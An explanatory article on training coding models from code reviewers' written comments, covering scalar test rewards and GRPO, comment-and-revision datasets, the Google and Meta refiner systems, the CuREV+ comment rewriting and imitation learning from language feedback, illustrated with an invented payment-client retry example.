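# Training coding models on the written comments of code reviewers

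## What a review comment tells a model that a test result does not

Language models that write code improve partly through feedback on code they have already written. Most of that feedback is numerical. A training program runs automated tests on the model's code and records whether it passed. Software projects also produce written feedback. When a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a program, a colleague usually reads it first and writes a *review comment* explaining what is wrong with it and what to do instead. Researchers have devised several ways to train code-writing models on these comments. The methods differ mainly in how much of the comment reaches the model.

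### How code review works

A programmer who wants to change a shared code base edits a copy of it and submits the difference for review. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, the submission is called a *pull request*, and the lines it adds, removes or alters are its *patch*. The code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes the steps that follow. The author sends the patch to one or more reviewers, who comment on it in a review tool. Some comments call for a change, and others only give information. The author responds with a new version, called the *revision*, and the exchange may repeat several times. Once the reviewers approve and the author has dealt with every comment, the author merges the change into the shared code.

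Reviewers look for bugs, but Google's engineers value review more for checking whether other people will be able to understand the code and maintain it as the code base grows. An automated test calls the code and checks the result, but it doesn't measure how easy the code is to understand or maintain.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which tests grade the solutions. Four maintainers of projects in that set reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others were rejected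 only for poor code quality. The agents could not respond to the review as a human author would, and the newest model in the sample dates from late 2025, so the share may well be different for current models.

Review comments on agents' code cover a good deal besides bugs. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agent-written pull requests into twelve themes. Function and logic accounted for 38.5 per cent, simplification and redundancy for 14 per cent, and build settings, configuration and defaults for 2.5 per cent. The model agreed with a human annotator on about 79 per cent of a test sample, so the small shares are uncertain. The study also does not separate people's comments from those of review bots.

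### How a coding model learns after pre-training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text and code. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler method of post-training. A person or a stronger model supplies a task and a good solution, and training raises the probability that the model being trained assigns to each token of that solution. The method needs a finished solution for every task.

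Reinforcement learning needs only a grader. The model in training, called the *policy*, makes its own attempts at the task, and the grader gives each complete attempt, or *rollout*, a single number called a *scalar reward*. For code, the grader usually runs tests and returns a *binary reward* (1 if they pass, 0 if they fail). *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training tasks for coding agents, lists the alternatives in use, including similarity to a known good patch, models that score an agent's individual actions, and rubrics (lists of written criteria).

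The grader's numbers still have to become a change in the policy. A common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy attempts the same task G times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt:

```
advantage of rollout i  =  r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_G) / G
```

Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The original version of GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a later variant, Dr. GRPO, does not. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with binary rewards, this choice changes how strongly each task counts but not the direction of a given task's update.

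If six of eight rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.75, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.25 and each failing one −0.75. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether or not the token affected the result. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick report that this happens in 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems.

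Developers often run the two methods in sequence. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent solved 31.9 per cent of 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt before this training. That rose to 35.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 39.6 per cent after GRPO with a reward for correctness alone.

### A patch that passes its tests

An invented case shows what a reward for correctness leaves out. A company's payment client, the module that sends charges to a payment provider, sometimes fails because the network drops a connection. An agent receives the task of making the client retry, and submits this:

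```python
def charge(session, order):
    delay = 1
    for attempt in range(5):
        try:
            return session.post(CHARGES_URL, json=order, timeout=30)
        except ConnectionError:
            if attempt == 4:
                raise
            time.sleep(delay)
            delay *= 2
```

The function tries up to five times and waits one second after the first failure, then two, four and eight, a scheme that programmers call exponential backoff. (Each order carries a unique key, so the provider will not charge a customer twice.) The tests simulate dropped connections and check that the charge goes through in the end. They all pass. A human reviewer then attaches this comment to the loop:

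> This loop duplicates `retry_with_backoff` in `common/backoff.py`, and a bug fixed in one copy will remain in the other. Please call the helper. The hard-coded 30-second timeout belongs in the configuration, because operations staff change timeouts without a release.

The agent answers with a revision:

```python
from common.backoff import retry_with_backoff
from common.config import settings

def charge(session, order):
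    return retry_with_backoff(
        lambda: session.post(CHARGES_URL, json=order,
                             timeout=settings.payment_timeout),
        attempts=5,
        retry_on=ConnectionError,
    )
```

The revision passes the same tests, the reviewer approves it, and it goes into the code base.

Coding agents seem prone to this sort of duplication. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests to one Python project with the functions already there, and scored each pull request's redundancy by its closest match. Agents averaged 0.2867 and people 0.1532. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the study covers only one project and uses a model to measure similarity in meaning. Huang and colleagues also found that reviewers wrote to agents in a more neutral or cheerful tone than to people, and inferred that reviewers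 overlook the copies. Tone is weak evidence for that, but the concern is reasonable, because a model can learn from review comments only about problems that reviewers noticed.

### What survives when the comment becomes a number

The comment on the payment client has five parts. The table lists them against three ways a training set might record the episode.

| Part of the comment | In the example | "Tests passed" | "Merged" | Score of 0.6 |
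|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The retry loop and the argument `timeout=30` | Lost | Recoverable if both versions of the code are on file | Lost |
| Diagnosis | The loop copies a helper; the timeout is hard-coded | Lost | Lost | A hint that something is amiss |
| Reason | Fixes will miss one copy; staff change timeouts between releases | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Remedy | Call the helper; read the timeout from the configuration | Lost | Present if the merged code is on file | Lost |
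| Implied general rule | Look for an existing helper before writing one; keep operational values out of the code | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A result of "tests passed" does more harm than no result would. Suppose five of the six passing rollouts in the earlier group contain their own loop and one calls the helper. All six have the same advantage of +0.25, so training makes the duplicate loop more likely, along with `timeout=30`. Further sampling can't correct this, because the grader returns 1 for both designs.

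A "merged" label applies to the final version of a patch and does not record the objection that led to it. The label is also noisy. When METR showed maintainers 47 human-written patches that had already been merged into their projects, without revealing where the patches came from, the maintainers accepted only about 68 per cent.

A record that includes the merged code preserves more of the information in the reviewer's comment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests, discarded more than four fifths of them as noise, and trained a model on about two million of the rest. The edits in their data go from the code before the pull request to the code after it. In the payment example, such an edit would contain the call to `retry_with_backoff`, and the model might learn to use it. But the edit would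 not include the rejected loop, and nothing would show that the call was what the reviewer cared about.

A score of 0.6 could come from a grader that compares texts. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a patch on a scale from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference patch. This graded reward trained a better repair model than a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The average exact-match reward was still close to zero when training ended. With the merged revision as the reference, the agent's loop, a patch that calls the helper with the wrong arguments, and a good patch in a different style might well all score 0.6.

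A model trained on scalar rewards can learn which approach is better by comparing scores across attempts, even if no single score contains the diagnosis. If loops score 0.6 and calls to the helper score 0.9, GRPO will favour the helper. But the policy has to call the helper by chance before there is anything to compare. If it does so in one rollout out of a hundred, a group of eight will include such a rollout about 8 per cent of the time. The reviewer names the helper and its file after a single attempt. Only experiments can determine how many samples this saves in practice.

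A study without written comments provides some experimental evidence that a training signal works better when it falls on the right part of the code. The training objective in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* also rewards the agent for checking its own work and assigns part of the credit to particular tokens. The agent trained this way solved 43.0 per cent of the held-out tasks. When the researchers shuffled that credit but kept its total the same, the agent solved 40.0 per cent. The difference is about eight tasks out of 270, so the result does not prove that location matters.

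Real comments often lack some of the five parts. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) inspected 383 human comments from a widely used dataset, each with the piece of code it referred to. They judged 184 unsuitable for teaching a model to write comments from that code alone: 98 asked for no change, 61 depended on something outside the visible code, and 25 were unclear. The payment comment would also have trouble meeting this standard, because `common/backoff.py` doesn't appear in the agent's patch, although an author with the whole repository open could act on the comment at once.

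### Between a score and a demonstration

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written feedback as richer than a scalar reward and cheaper than a full demonstration. The paper uses this claim to motivate its method but does not measure either difference, so the two comparisons are worth examining separately.

A binary reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, and less if the outcome is predictable. For a policy that passes 95 per cent of the time, the average is about 0.29 bits. A score in hundredths could carry up to 6.7 bits. A comment of some forty words can carry far more, although much of that is phrasing, and nobody has a formula for how much is useful. A demonstration, here the finished revision, is more detailed than a comment because it specifies every token of the answer, but it omits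 the reason and the general rule, both of which the reviewer stated or clearly implied.

A review comment takes less human work than a demonstration, because the reviewer reads the patch and writes a few sentences instead of doing the job. Reviewers have already done this for many past pull requests. The two million in Zhu and colleagues' training set have an average of 2.1 comments each. Test results take no human time once the tests exist, but they do require computation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, applies GRPO to coding tasks built from GitHub pull requests. For every reward, the system must start an isolated environment and run a test suite after the agent has made tens to hundreds of tool calls. The run used only about 4,000 tasks.

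### People, models and tools as sources of feedback

Researchers use "written feedback" to mean three quite different things, and many results that look relevant to code review come from experiments without a human reviewer.

Human review comments draw on knowledge of the project that may not be written down anywhere else, such as that operations staff change timeouts between releases. They are also scarce during training, because a reviewer writes each comment about a particular patch, while a policy may sample a thousand new patches that no reviewer has seen.

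A *critique* is any written judgement that says what is wrong with an output, whoever or whatever wrote it. Experiments usually use model-written critiques because a model can write one for every rollout. Their quality depends on the model and on what it is given to read. For example, a model that reads only the agent's patch cannot find a duplicate helper elsewhere in the codebase.

Tool output, such as a compiler error or a message from a failed test, is exact and repeatable for the faults that the tool checks for. On the payment patch, the tests produce no errors. An agent can also rerun the tests while it works for a user, as Song and colleagues point out, but it usually has no human comment then, so it has to learn from human comments during training. An improvement from training on error messages is therefore poor evidence that comments on design would bring one too.

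### Four routes from a comment to a training signal

Researchers have found four main ways to use a critique to change the policy. One is to revise the code in response to the critique and fine-tune the policy to produce the revision without seeing the critique, as in imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). In self-distillation, the policy makes predictions after reading the critique, and training then teaches it to make the same predictions without it. A third method trains the policy on the critique's own words, for instance by having it predict what the reviewer will write about a patch. Finally, a *reward model*, which scores outputs, can use review comments to judge new code, so that a hand-written retry loop scores lower than a call to the existing helper function.

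## Pairing comments with revisions and training a model to act on them

A review thread contains remarks, replies and several versions of the code, and much of this is not useful for training. Researchers therefore turn each thread into records with four fields: the task, the code before the comment, the comment and the code after it. The most direct use of these records is to train a *refiner*, a model that reads the task, the original code and the comment, and writes the revised code. Google and Meta have added refiners to their internal code review tools.

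### From a review thread to a record

Building a record begins with finding the commit (a saved set of changes) that addresses the comment. Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, counts a comment as resolved if the code's author later changed the line it was attached to. The company labelled more than 53,000 comments this way to train a classifier. The rule can mislabel a comment if the author changes the line for an unrelated reason, or fixes the problem in another file and leaves the line alone.

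The commit that answers a comment often contains other edits too, because code authors tend to deal with several comments in one new version. At Meta, annotators read each comment beside the patch that followed it and picked out the lines that answered it (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, 2025). At Google, Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues insert the reviewer's remark into the file as if it were an ordinary code comment, at the first line the reviewer marked (*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, 2024). If the file is too long for the model, they cut the lines furthest from the remark.

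Reviewers also rely on information outside the patch, some of which a program can recover. Pull request descriptions often contain little more than "Fixes #123", so Zhu and colleagues fetched the title and text of every linked issue and added them to the record. They also replayed each edit on the old code and discarded the record unless the result matched the new code exactly.

The last step is to drop comments that ask for no change. Meta's annotators kept a pair only if the comment called for a code change and gave a clear instruction, and the patch addressed it accurately. About 2,900 of 5,000 pairs passed, even though Meta had already excluded changes that failed a test, a build or an automated style check. A filter that dropped every question would lose useful comments. Frömmgen and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who asks whether a field can ever become null, which implies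 a request to handle that case if it can.

Google's training examples also leave out comments on a whole file or a whole change. That makes sense for a model that edits near a given line. But an objection to the overall design may not apply to any single line, so the examples probably overrepresent small local fixes.

For the payment client, the record might look like this:

```text
TASK
Make the payment client retry when the network drops a connection.

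CONTEXT
common/backoff.py:  def retry_with_backoff(call, attempts, retry_on)
common/config.py:   settings.payment_timeout = 30

CODE BEFORE, WITH THE COMMENT IN PLACE
def charge(session, order):
    delay = 1
    # REVIEW: This loop duplicates `retry_with_backoff` in
    # `common/backoff.py`, and a bug fixed in one copy will remain
    # in the other. Please call the helper. The hard-coded 30-second
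    # timeout belongs in the configuration, because operations staff
    # change timeouts without a release.
    for attempt in range(5):
        try:
            return session.post(CHARGES_URL, json=order, timeout=30)
        except ConnectionError:
            if attempt == 4:
                raise
            time.sleep(delay)
            delay *= 2

CODE AFTER
from common.backoff import retry_with_backoff
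from common.config import settings

def charge(session, order):
    return retry_with_backoff(
        lambda: session.post(CHARGES_URL, json=order,
                             timeout=settings.payment_timeout),
        attempts=5,
        retry_on=ConnectionError,
    )
```

The context lines come from outside the patch. Without them, the refiner could copy the helper's name from the comment, but it would have to guess the argument names `attempts` and `retry_on`. The comment also contains two requests, and a tidier dataset would put each in its own record. But the agent replaced the whole function at once, so to separate the two edits, someone would have to write an intermediate version that nobody submitted.

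### Why raw records are poor

Some of the noise is easy to find. In Zhu and colleagues' raw collection, 38 per cent of pull requests changed no core source file, 25 per cent showed signs of automated accounts, and nearly 25 per cent never reached the main code base (some had more than one of these faults). A script can catch most such cases without analysing the review text.

Judging the comments themselves is harder. Of the comments that Centellas-Claros and colleagues judged unsuitable, 44 could not have been written from the code change alone, 14 were about lines elsewhere in the same file, 56 asked for clarification without requesting a change, and 20 were too vague or incomplete to act on.

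Unlike the comment-writing models the study addressed, a refiner receives the comment as input, so it does not have to work out what the reviewer noticed, but it does need the information the author used to act on the comment. If the record for the payment client leaves out `common/backoff.py`, training still pushes the refiner to produce the right argument names, even though nothing in its input shows what they are. A model trained on many such records may learn to make names up.

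Centellas-Claros and colleagues also tried using language models to filter out unsuitable pairs. With its best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.65 on the good pairs in their sample, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. GPT-4o-mini rejected nearly all the pairs. With the shortest prompt, 87 per cent of the pairs it accepted were good, but it found only 20 per cent of the good pairs. Adding descriptions of the kinds of unsuitable comment to the prompt made little difference. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

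Labelled examples seem to help more than descriptions. Meta fine-tuned a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) on 7,500 human-labelled pairs of comments and revisions. In a test on 700 other pairs, the model accepted 75 per cent of the good ones, and 88 per cent of the pairs it accepted were good. The comparison is only a rough one, because Meta used its own data and was selecting pairs for a refiner.

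Ambiguous approvals, disagreements between reviewers and comments from AI reviewers add further noise. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026), comments from AI reviewers make up a substantial part of the review activity on AI-authored pull requests.

### Rewriting vague comments

A vague comment may still contain a sound point, so some researchers try to repair such comments instead of discarding them. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) started with 176,613 human comments from the public collection that Centellas-Claros and colleagues sampled. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than Meta's filter, to score every comment for relevance, clarity and conciseness, and to label it as civil or uncivil. They removed 5,895 comments as irrelevant, including "Same here etc :)", and kept 92,894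 good comments as the reviewers wrote them. To rewrite each of the remaining 77,824, they gave Llama the code change and ten good comments as examples of style.

The resulting dataset is called CuREV+. In an earlier version, CuREV, Llama rewrote every comment, and about three quarters of the rewrites began with "Consider".

To test whether the new comments were more useful, the researchers had DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a small code-writing model, revise code using a review comment. They used the same 20,000 review episodes for each version of the dataset.

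| Comments in the prompt | CodeBLEU | Exact matches | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human comments | 0.36 | 408 | 2.0% |
| CuREV (all rewritten) | 0.44 | 445 | 2.2% |
| CuREV+ (poor ones rewritten) | 0.49 | 463 | 2.3% |

An exact match is an output identical to the revision that the human author wrote. CodeBLEU gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines four measures of similarity, usually with equal weight:

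```
CodeBLEU = 1/4 × ( overlap of short token sequences
                 + the same, with extra weight on keywords
                 + overlap of syntax trees
                 + overlap of data flow )
```

A syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of the code, and data flow records which values feed into which variables. Neither metric runs the code. In the payment example, swapping the order of `attempts=5` and `retry_on=ConnectionError` would leave the behaviour unchanged but break the exact match. Writing `attempts=1` would stop the client from retrying, yet the CodeBLEU score would stay high.

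The rewritten comments brought the model's output noticeably closer to the human revisions, but CuREV+ produced only 55 more exact matches than the original comments. The experiment also didn't involve training the refiner. It shows that a model follows clearer comments better when they are in its prompt. This makes it plausible that clearer comments would also be better training data, but doesn't establish it.

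Ben Sghaier and colleagues did fine-tune the same model for a different job, writing review comments. Its score for overlap with the reference comments was 7.71 when trained on the original data and 11.05 when trained on CuREV+. But each trained model was tested against reference comments from its own version of the dataset, and cleaned-up comments are probably easier to predict.

In at least one of the study's own examples, the rewriting changed what the reviewer meant. The reviewer had asked, rudely, whether an invalid object should have the ID −1 or 0. The CuREV version is an instruction to return 0, while the CuREV+ version is a suggestion to use a more explicit value or an exception. Those are different changes to the code, and the reviewer had not settled on either. Other rewrites are harmless, such as one that turns a complaint about an access modifier into a plain request to make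 it private.

Across the dataset, the share of comments that Llama classed as prescribing an action rose from 62.6 to 92.2 per cent, which suggests that many questions became instructions. The researchers' main evidence that the rewritten comments kept their meaning is BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. The comments rewritten for CuREV+ averaged 0.896 against the originals. But "return 0 instead of −1" and "return −1 instead of 0" would also score as very similar on such a measure, though they are opposite instructions. The researchers left a study with human developers to future work.

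Llama also saw the code while rewriting the comments, so it could add suggestions the reviewer hadn't made. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a 70-billion-parameter model's suggestions to a much smaller one. Suppose the payment reviewer had written only "Don't we have something for this?" A model that saw only the patch might rewrite this as a request to move the loop into a new helper function, and the refiner would then add a second helper to the code base. Checking whether the author's actual revision makes the change requested in the rewritten comment would catch many such errors.

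### The refiner and its training loss

Let *x* be the task, *c* the code before the comment, *f* the comment, and *y* the revision, which consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ in order. A refiner with parameters θ is a probability distribution over revisions, p_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*, *f*). Supervised fine-tuning adjusts θ to minimise this loss, averaged over all the records:

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t  log p_θ( y_t | x, c, f, y_1, ..., y_(t−1) )
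```

The loss is small when the refiner gives high probability to each token of the author's revision, given everything before it. The loss usually covers only the revision's tokens, so the refiner does not learn to write comments.

The probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate how the comment helps. Suppose `retry_with_backoff` is a single token. A model that sees only the patch might give it a probability of 0.05, which adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If the model also sees the comment, the probability might be 0.9, which adds about 0.1. Because the comment contains the name, the refiner mainly has to learn where to use it. Other parts of the revision are harder to produce. For instance, the 5 in `attempts=5` comes from `range(5)` in the old loop, and the argument's name comes from the helper's signature.

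The loss treats the author's revision as the only right answer, so a refiner that puts its probability on an equally good revision with a different layout has a high loss. The training data also contains no bad revisions, so the refiner never sees a change labeled as a misreading of the comment.

### Google's early system

In May 2023, Google announced one of the first refiners in everyday use, developed with a training method called DIDACT. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) bases the method on the observation that programmers build software in small steps, such as editing, fixing a broken build or answering a review. Google trained the model on more than 3 billion examples of such activities, about 60 million of them from code review. For the final fine-tuning on comment resolution, the developers used only human comments attached to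 particular lines.

The tool shows an edit only if the model gives it a high enough probability. Google's developers choose this threshold using reviews held out from training. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that they set it so that half of the suggested edits would be correct, and that the model then addressed 52 per cent of comments in offline tests.

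Later papers quote a much lower figure. Rahman and colleagues, for example, write that Google's developers used the model's edits to address 7.5 per cent of reviewer comments. The number comes from Frömmgen and colleagues' 2024 paper, where it is the share of *all* reviewer comments that code authors addressed by applying a suggested edit.

The launch figures explain most of the gap. The model made a confident suggestion for around half of the relevant comments. Authors opened about 40 per cent of the suggestions and applied 40 to 50 per cent of those they opened. Together, these rates imply that authors applied a suggestion for 8 to 10 per cent of relevant comments. The system is now mainly of historical interest because its model is from a much earlier generation than today's coding agents.

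### MetaMateCR

Meta's system, MetaMateCR, is the best-documented industrial case because its developers tested several models and measured the effect on reviewers. Meta's own engineers wrote all the comments.

The first training set contained the 2,900 pairs that passed the annotators' checks. Contract workers then spent 14 weeks raising the number of human-labelled pairs to 18,000. The 8-billion-parameter filter added 46,000 more in less than a day, for a total of 64,000. If the filter was as precise on this material as in its test, about one in eight of its additions was unsuitable. Meta's developers judged that a larger dataset could make up for a slight loss of quality.

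They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and compared the resulting models with GPT-4o, which had no special training. The offline test used 206 hand-checked pairs. A model scored an exact match only if its patch made the whole file identical to the version the engineer had submitted.

| Model | Training pairs | Exact match offline | Actionable comments resolved with the model's patch |
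|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 59.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama, small dataset | 2,900 | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama, large dataset | 64,000 | 68.0% | 19.8% |

GPT-4o's 59 per cent is impressive for a model that had not been trained on Meta's private code. It suggests that a clear comment and the code it refers to often contain enough information to determine the revision. The best Llama model matched 18 more of the 206 revisions. With so few test cases, each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points.

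The improvement over GPT-4o also cannot come from the comment pairs alone. Meta had first trained Llama on its internal code, while GPT-4o had no exposure to the company's conventions. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer asks for a check that a dictionary contains a key. GPT-4o used an outdated PHP function, while the Llama models used constructs from Hack, Meta's own descendant of PHP. The model trained on the larger dataset also had a context window of 128,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the model trained on the smaller one, so its higher score may not be due to the extra pairs alone.

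These rates are far above the 2 per cent in the CuREV+ study, but that study tested a small model on noisy public data, while this one tested large models on pairs that experts had chosen for their clarity. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on… Automating Code Review*, surveyed 24 studies in this field and found substantial variation in how researchers define the tasks, build the datasets and measure success.

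Before deploying its own models, Meta ran a randomized trial with GPT-4o to check that the suggested patches would not slow down code review. But when reviewers could see the patches, code changes spent 5.5 per cent longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7 per cent more time looking at them. Maddila and colleagues found that reviewers felt obliged to check each patch generated from their comments. Meta then changed the interface to show the patches in full to code authors but collapse them for reviewers. A second randomized trial found no statistically significant slowdown, and authors accepted the patches about as often as before.

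The production figures in the last column of the table are weaker evidence. Meta gave each new Llama model to all engineers at once, so the comparison is between successive periods from November 2024 to March 2025, and something besides the model may have changed. Still, the share of actionable comments that authors resolved with a generated patch nearly doubled. The system normally shows a patch only if it builds and passes automated checks and tests. The published rates imply that it had a patch to show for about half of actionable comments with GPT-4o and more than two thirds with the best Llama model.

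Even then, authors used the generated patch for only about one actionable comment in five. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Meta's tracking misses some patches that authors copied and then edited. Real comments are also less tidy than the 206 in the test set.

### When nobody has written a comment

A refiner improves code only after someone has commented on it. Suppose the same agent writes a refund client a month after the payment review, again with its own retry loop and a fixed timeout. Training changed only the refiner, so the agent is no less likely to repeat the mistake. A reviewer has to notice the duplication and explain it again before the refiner can help.

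Imitation learning from language feedback goes further by using a refiner to produce training examples for the policy itself. Its developers tested the refiner against a control with unrelated feedback. A model could also write the missing comment, provided it can see enough of the code base to find the helper.

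## Imitating revisions made from written feedback

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) fine-tunes the policy on revisions without the comments that led to them, so the policy should write better code before any review. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues introduced the method for code in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), using comments that people were paid to write on a small model's programs. The results are encouraging, but they come from 100 test problems. The method also relies on tests to separate good revisions from bad ones, which is a problem for comments on design.

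### One round of ILF

1. The policy attempts each task many times, and the developers collect programs that fail the tests.
2. A person reads one failing program per task and writes what is wrong with it and how to fix it.
3. A refiner reads the task, the program and the comment, and writes several revisions.
4. The developers run the tests on the revisions and discard those that fail.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to produce a passing revision from the task description alone.

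In one of the paper's examples, the task is to sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorts the list and adds up the first three numbers, even if some are negative. The comment points this out, and the revised program removes numbers that aren't positive before sorting. The resulting training example would pair the original request with the corrected program and omit the mistake.

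Chen and colleagues designed ILF around comments so that people wouldn't have to repair the code themselves, which can involve restructuring it, reading documentation and testing. Developers can repeat the process with the improved model, which will make different mistakes and need new comments.

### The forerunner in text summarization

Much of the same group had already tried the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 model-written summaries. A version of GPT-3 produced 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revision whose wording was closest to the comment. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test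 covered only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of five percentage points.

The model used the comments. Of the revisions chosen for training, 72 per cent took up at least one point from the comment, compared with 15 per cent when the model revised a summary without seeing any comment. Only the largest model could use comments reliably enough to be useful. On the simpler task of deleting particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the next largest model 8.7 per cent.

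Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, expanded the experiment to 5,000 posts and hired annotators to write the comments. ILF's advantage was smaller than before. Judges preferred the ILF model's summaries to new, better human summaries 31.3 per cent of the time, against 28.9 per cent for a model fine-tuned directly on human summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. With only 100 comments, ILF did worse than an existing instruction-following model, the reverse of the earlier result. The researchers suspect this was due to the style of the comments. The comments they had written themselves for the earlier work often described what the better summary should contain, while the annotators' comments were more varied. If they are right, a review comment that states the fix will help ILF more than one that only identifies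 the problem.

### The objective

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, derive the method from an ideal that no one can sample from directly. Let *x* be the task, *c* the policy's original program, *f* the comment and *y* the revision, as before. The ideal policy would give each program a probability that depends only on its quality:

```
π*(y | x)  ∝  exp( β · R(y, x) )
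```

*R* is the reward, which for code is the binary result of the tests. The constant β sets how strongly the ideal policy favours programs with higher reward. At β = 5, a passing program is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as a failing one. As β grows, the total probability of the failing programs shrinks towards zero, with the rest spread equally over the passing programs.

Training should bring the real policy, π_θ, close to this ideal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

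```
KL(π*, π_θ)  =  Σ_y  π*(y | x) · log [ π*(y | x) / π_θ(y | x) ]
```

The ratio compares the ideal probability of a program with the policy's probability. The factor in front makes the comparison count most for programs that the ideal policy would often write. The sum is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it becomes large if the policy gives very little probability to good programs. Only π_θ changes during training, so minimising the divergence amounts to minimising a simpler loss:

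```
L(θ)  =  − Σ_y  π*(y | x) · log π_θ(y | x)
```

This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, with training programs drawn from the ideal policy. But nobody has an ideal policy to draw from. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing programs from some other distribution, *q*, and correcting for the difference with a weight:

```
L(θ)  =  − Σ_y  q(y | x) · [ π*(y | x) / q(y | x) ] · log π_θ(y | x)
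```

The two *q*s cancel, so in principle any *q* will do as long as it can produce every program that the ideal policy can. In practice, developers can afford only a few samples, and those are useful only if *q* often proposes good programs. The policy itself is a poor choice for tasks that it nearly always fails. ILF builds a better *q* out of five factors:

```
q(y | x)  ∝  sum over c and f of

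    π_θ(c | x)             the policy writes a program c
  × [c fails]              1 if c fails the tests, otherwise 0
  × p(f | x, c)            a person writes a comment f on c
  × p_ref(y | x, c, f)     the refiner writes a revision y
  × [y passes]             1 if y passes the tests, otherwise 0
```

Because *c* comes from the policy, the comments address mistakes that this policy makes. The test on *c* saves annotators from commenting on correct programs. The comment makes the refiner more likely to produce programs that fix the mistake, so passing revisions are common enough to find. The test on *y* then removes failed attempts, which guarantees that every training program is correct.

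The weights are still a problem, because computing *q* would require the probability of a person writing each possible comment. Chen and colleagues assume that *q* is roughly constant across the revisions they sample, on the grounds that human feedback is of high quality. They also let β become very large, so that only the best revision, *y*\*, counts:

```
L(θ)  ≈  − average over tasks of  log π_θ( y* | x )
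```

Imitating revisions made from written feedback is ordinary fine-tuning on one good revision per task. With a pass-or-fail reward, all passing revisions score the same, so one was chosen at random in the experiment.

Under the assumption about *q*, the policy can pick up the refiner's biases. Suppose that nine out of ten passing revisions from a refiner contain a hand-written loop and one calls a library function. The ideal policy would give each individual passing program the same probability, but without the correcting weights, the policy learns to favor loops as the refiner does. The derivation explains why fine-tuning on good revisions is sensible, but it doesn't predict that revisions will train a better policy than other correct programs.

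### The experiment on Python problems

The policy was CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises for beginners. Each has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests. The researchers included one of the tests in the prompt to make the task clear.

The untrained model wrote 30 programs for each task, and for 321 tasks none of them passed. Annotators looked at up to ten failing programs per task and chose one that seemed easy to correct. They commented on it in one to four sentences, without writing out whole lines of code, and then revised the program themselves with as few edits as possible. The researchers kept the 195 annotations in which the comment was correct, the revision passed the tests and the edits were small compared with the program. This selection favours mistakes that a person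 can explain briefly and fix locally, so the results may not carry over to programs that need a complete rewrite.

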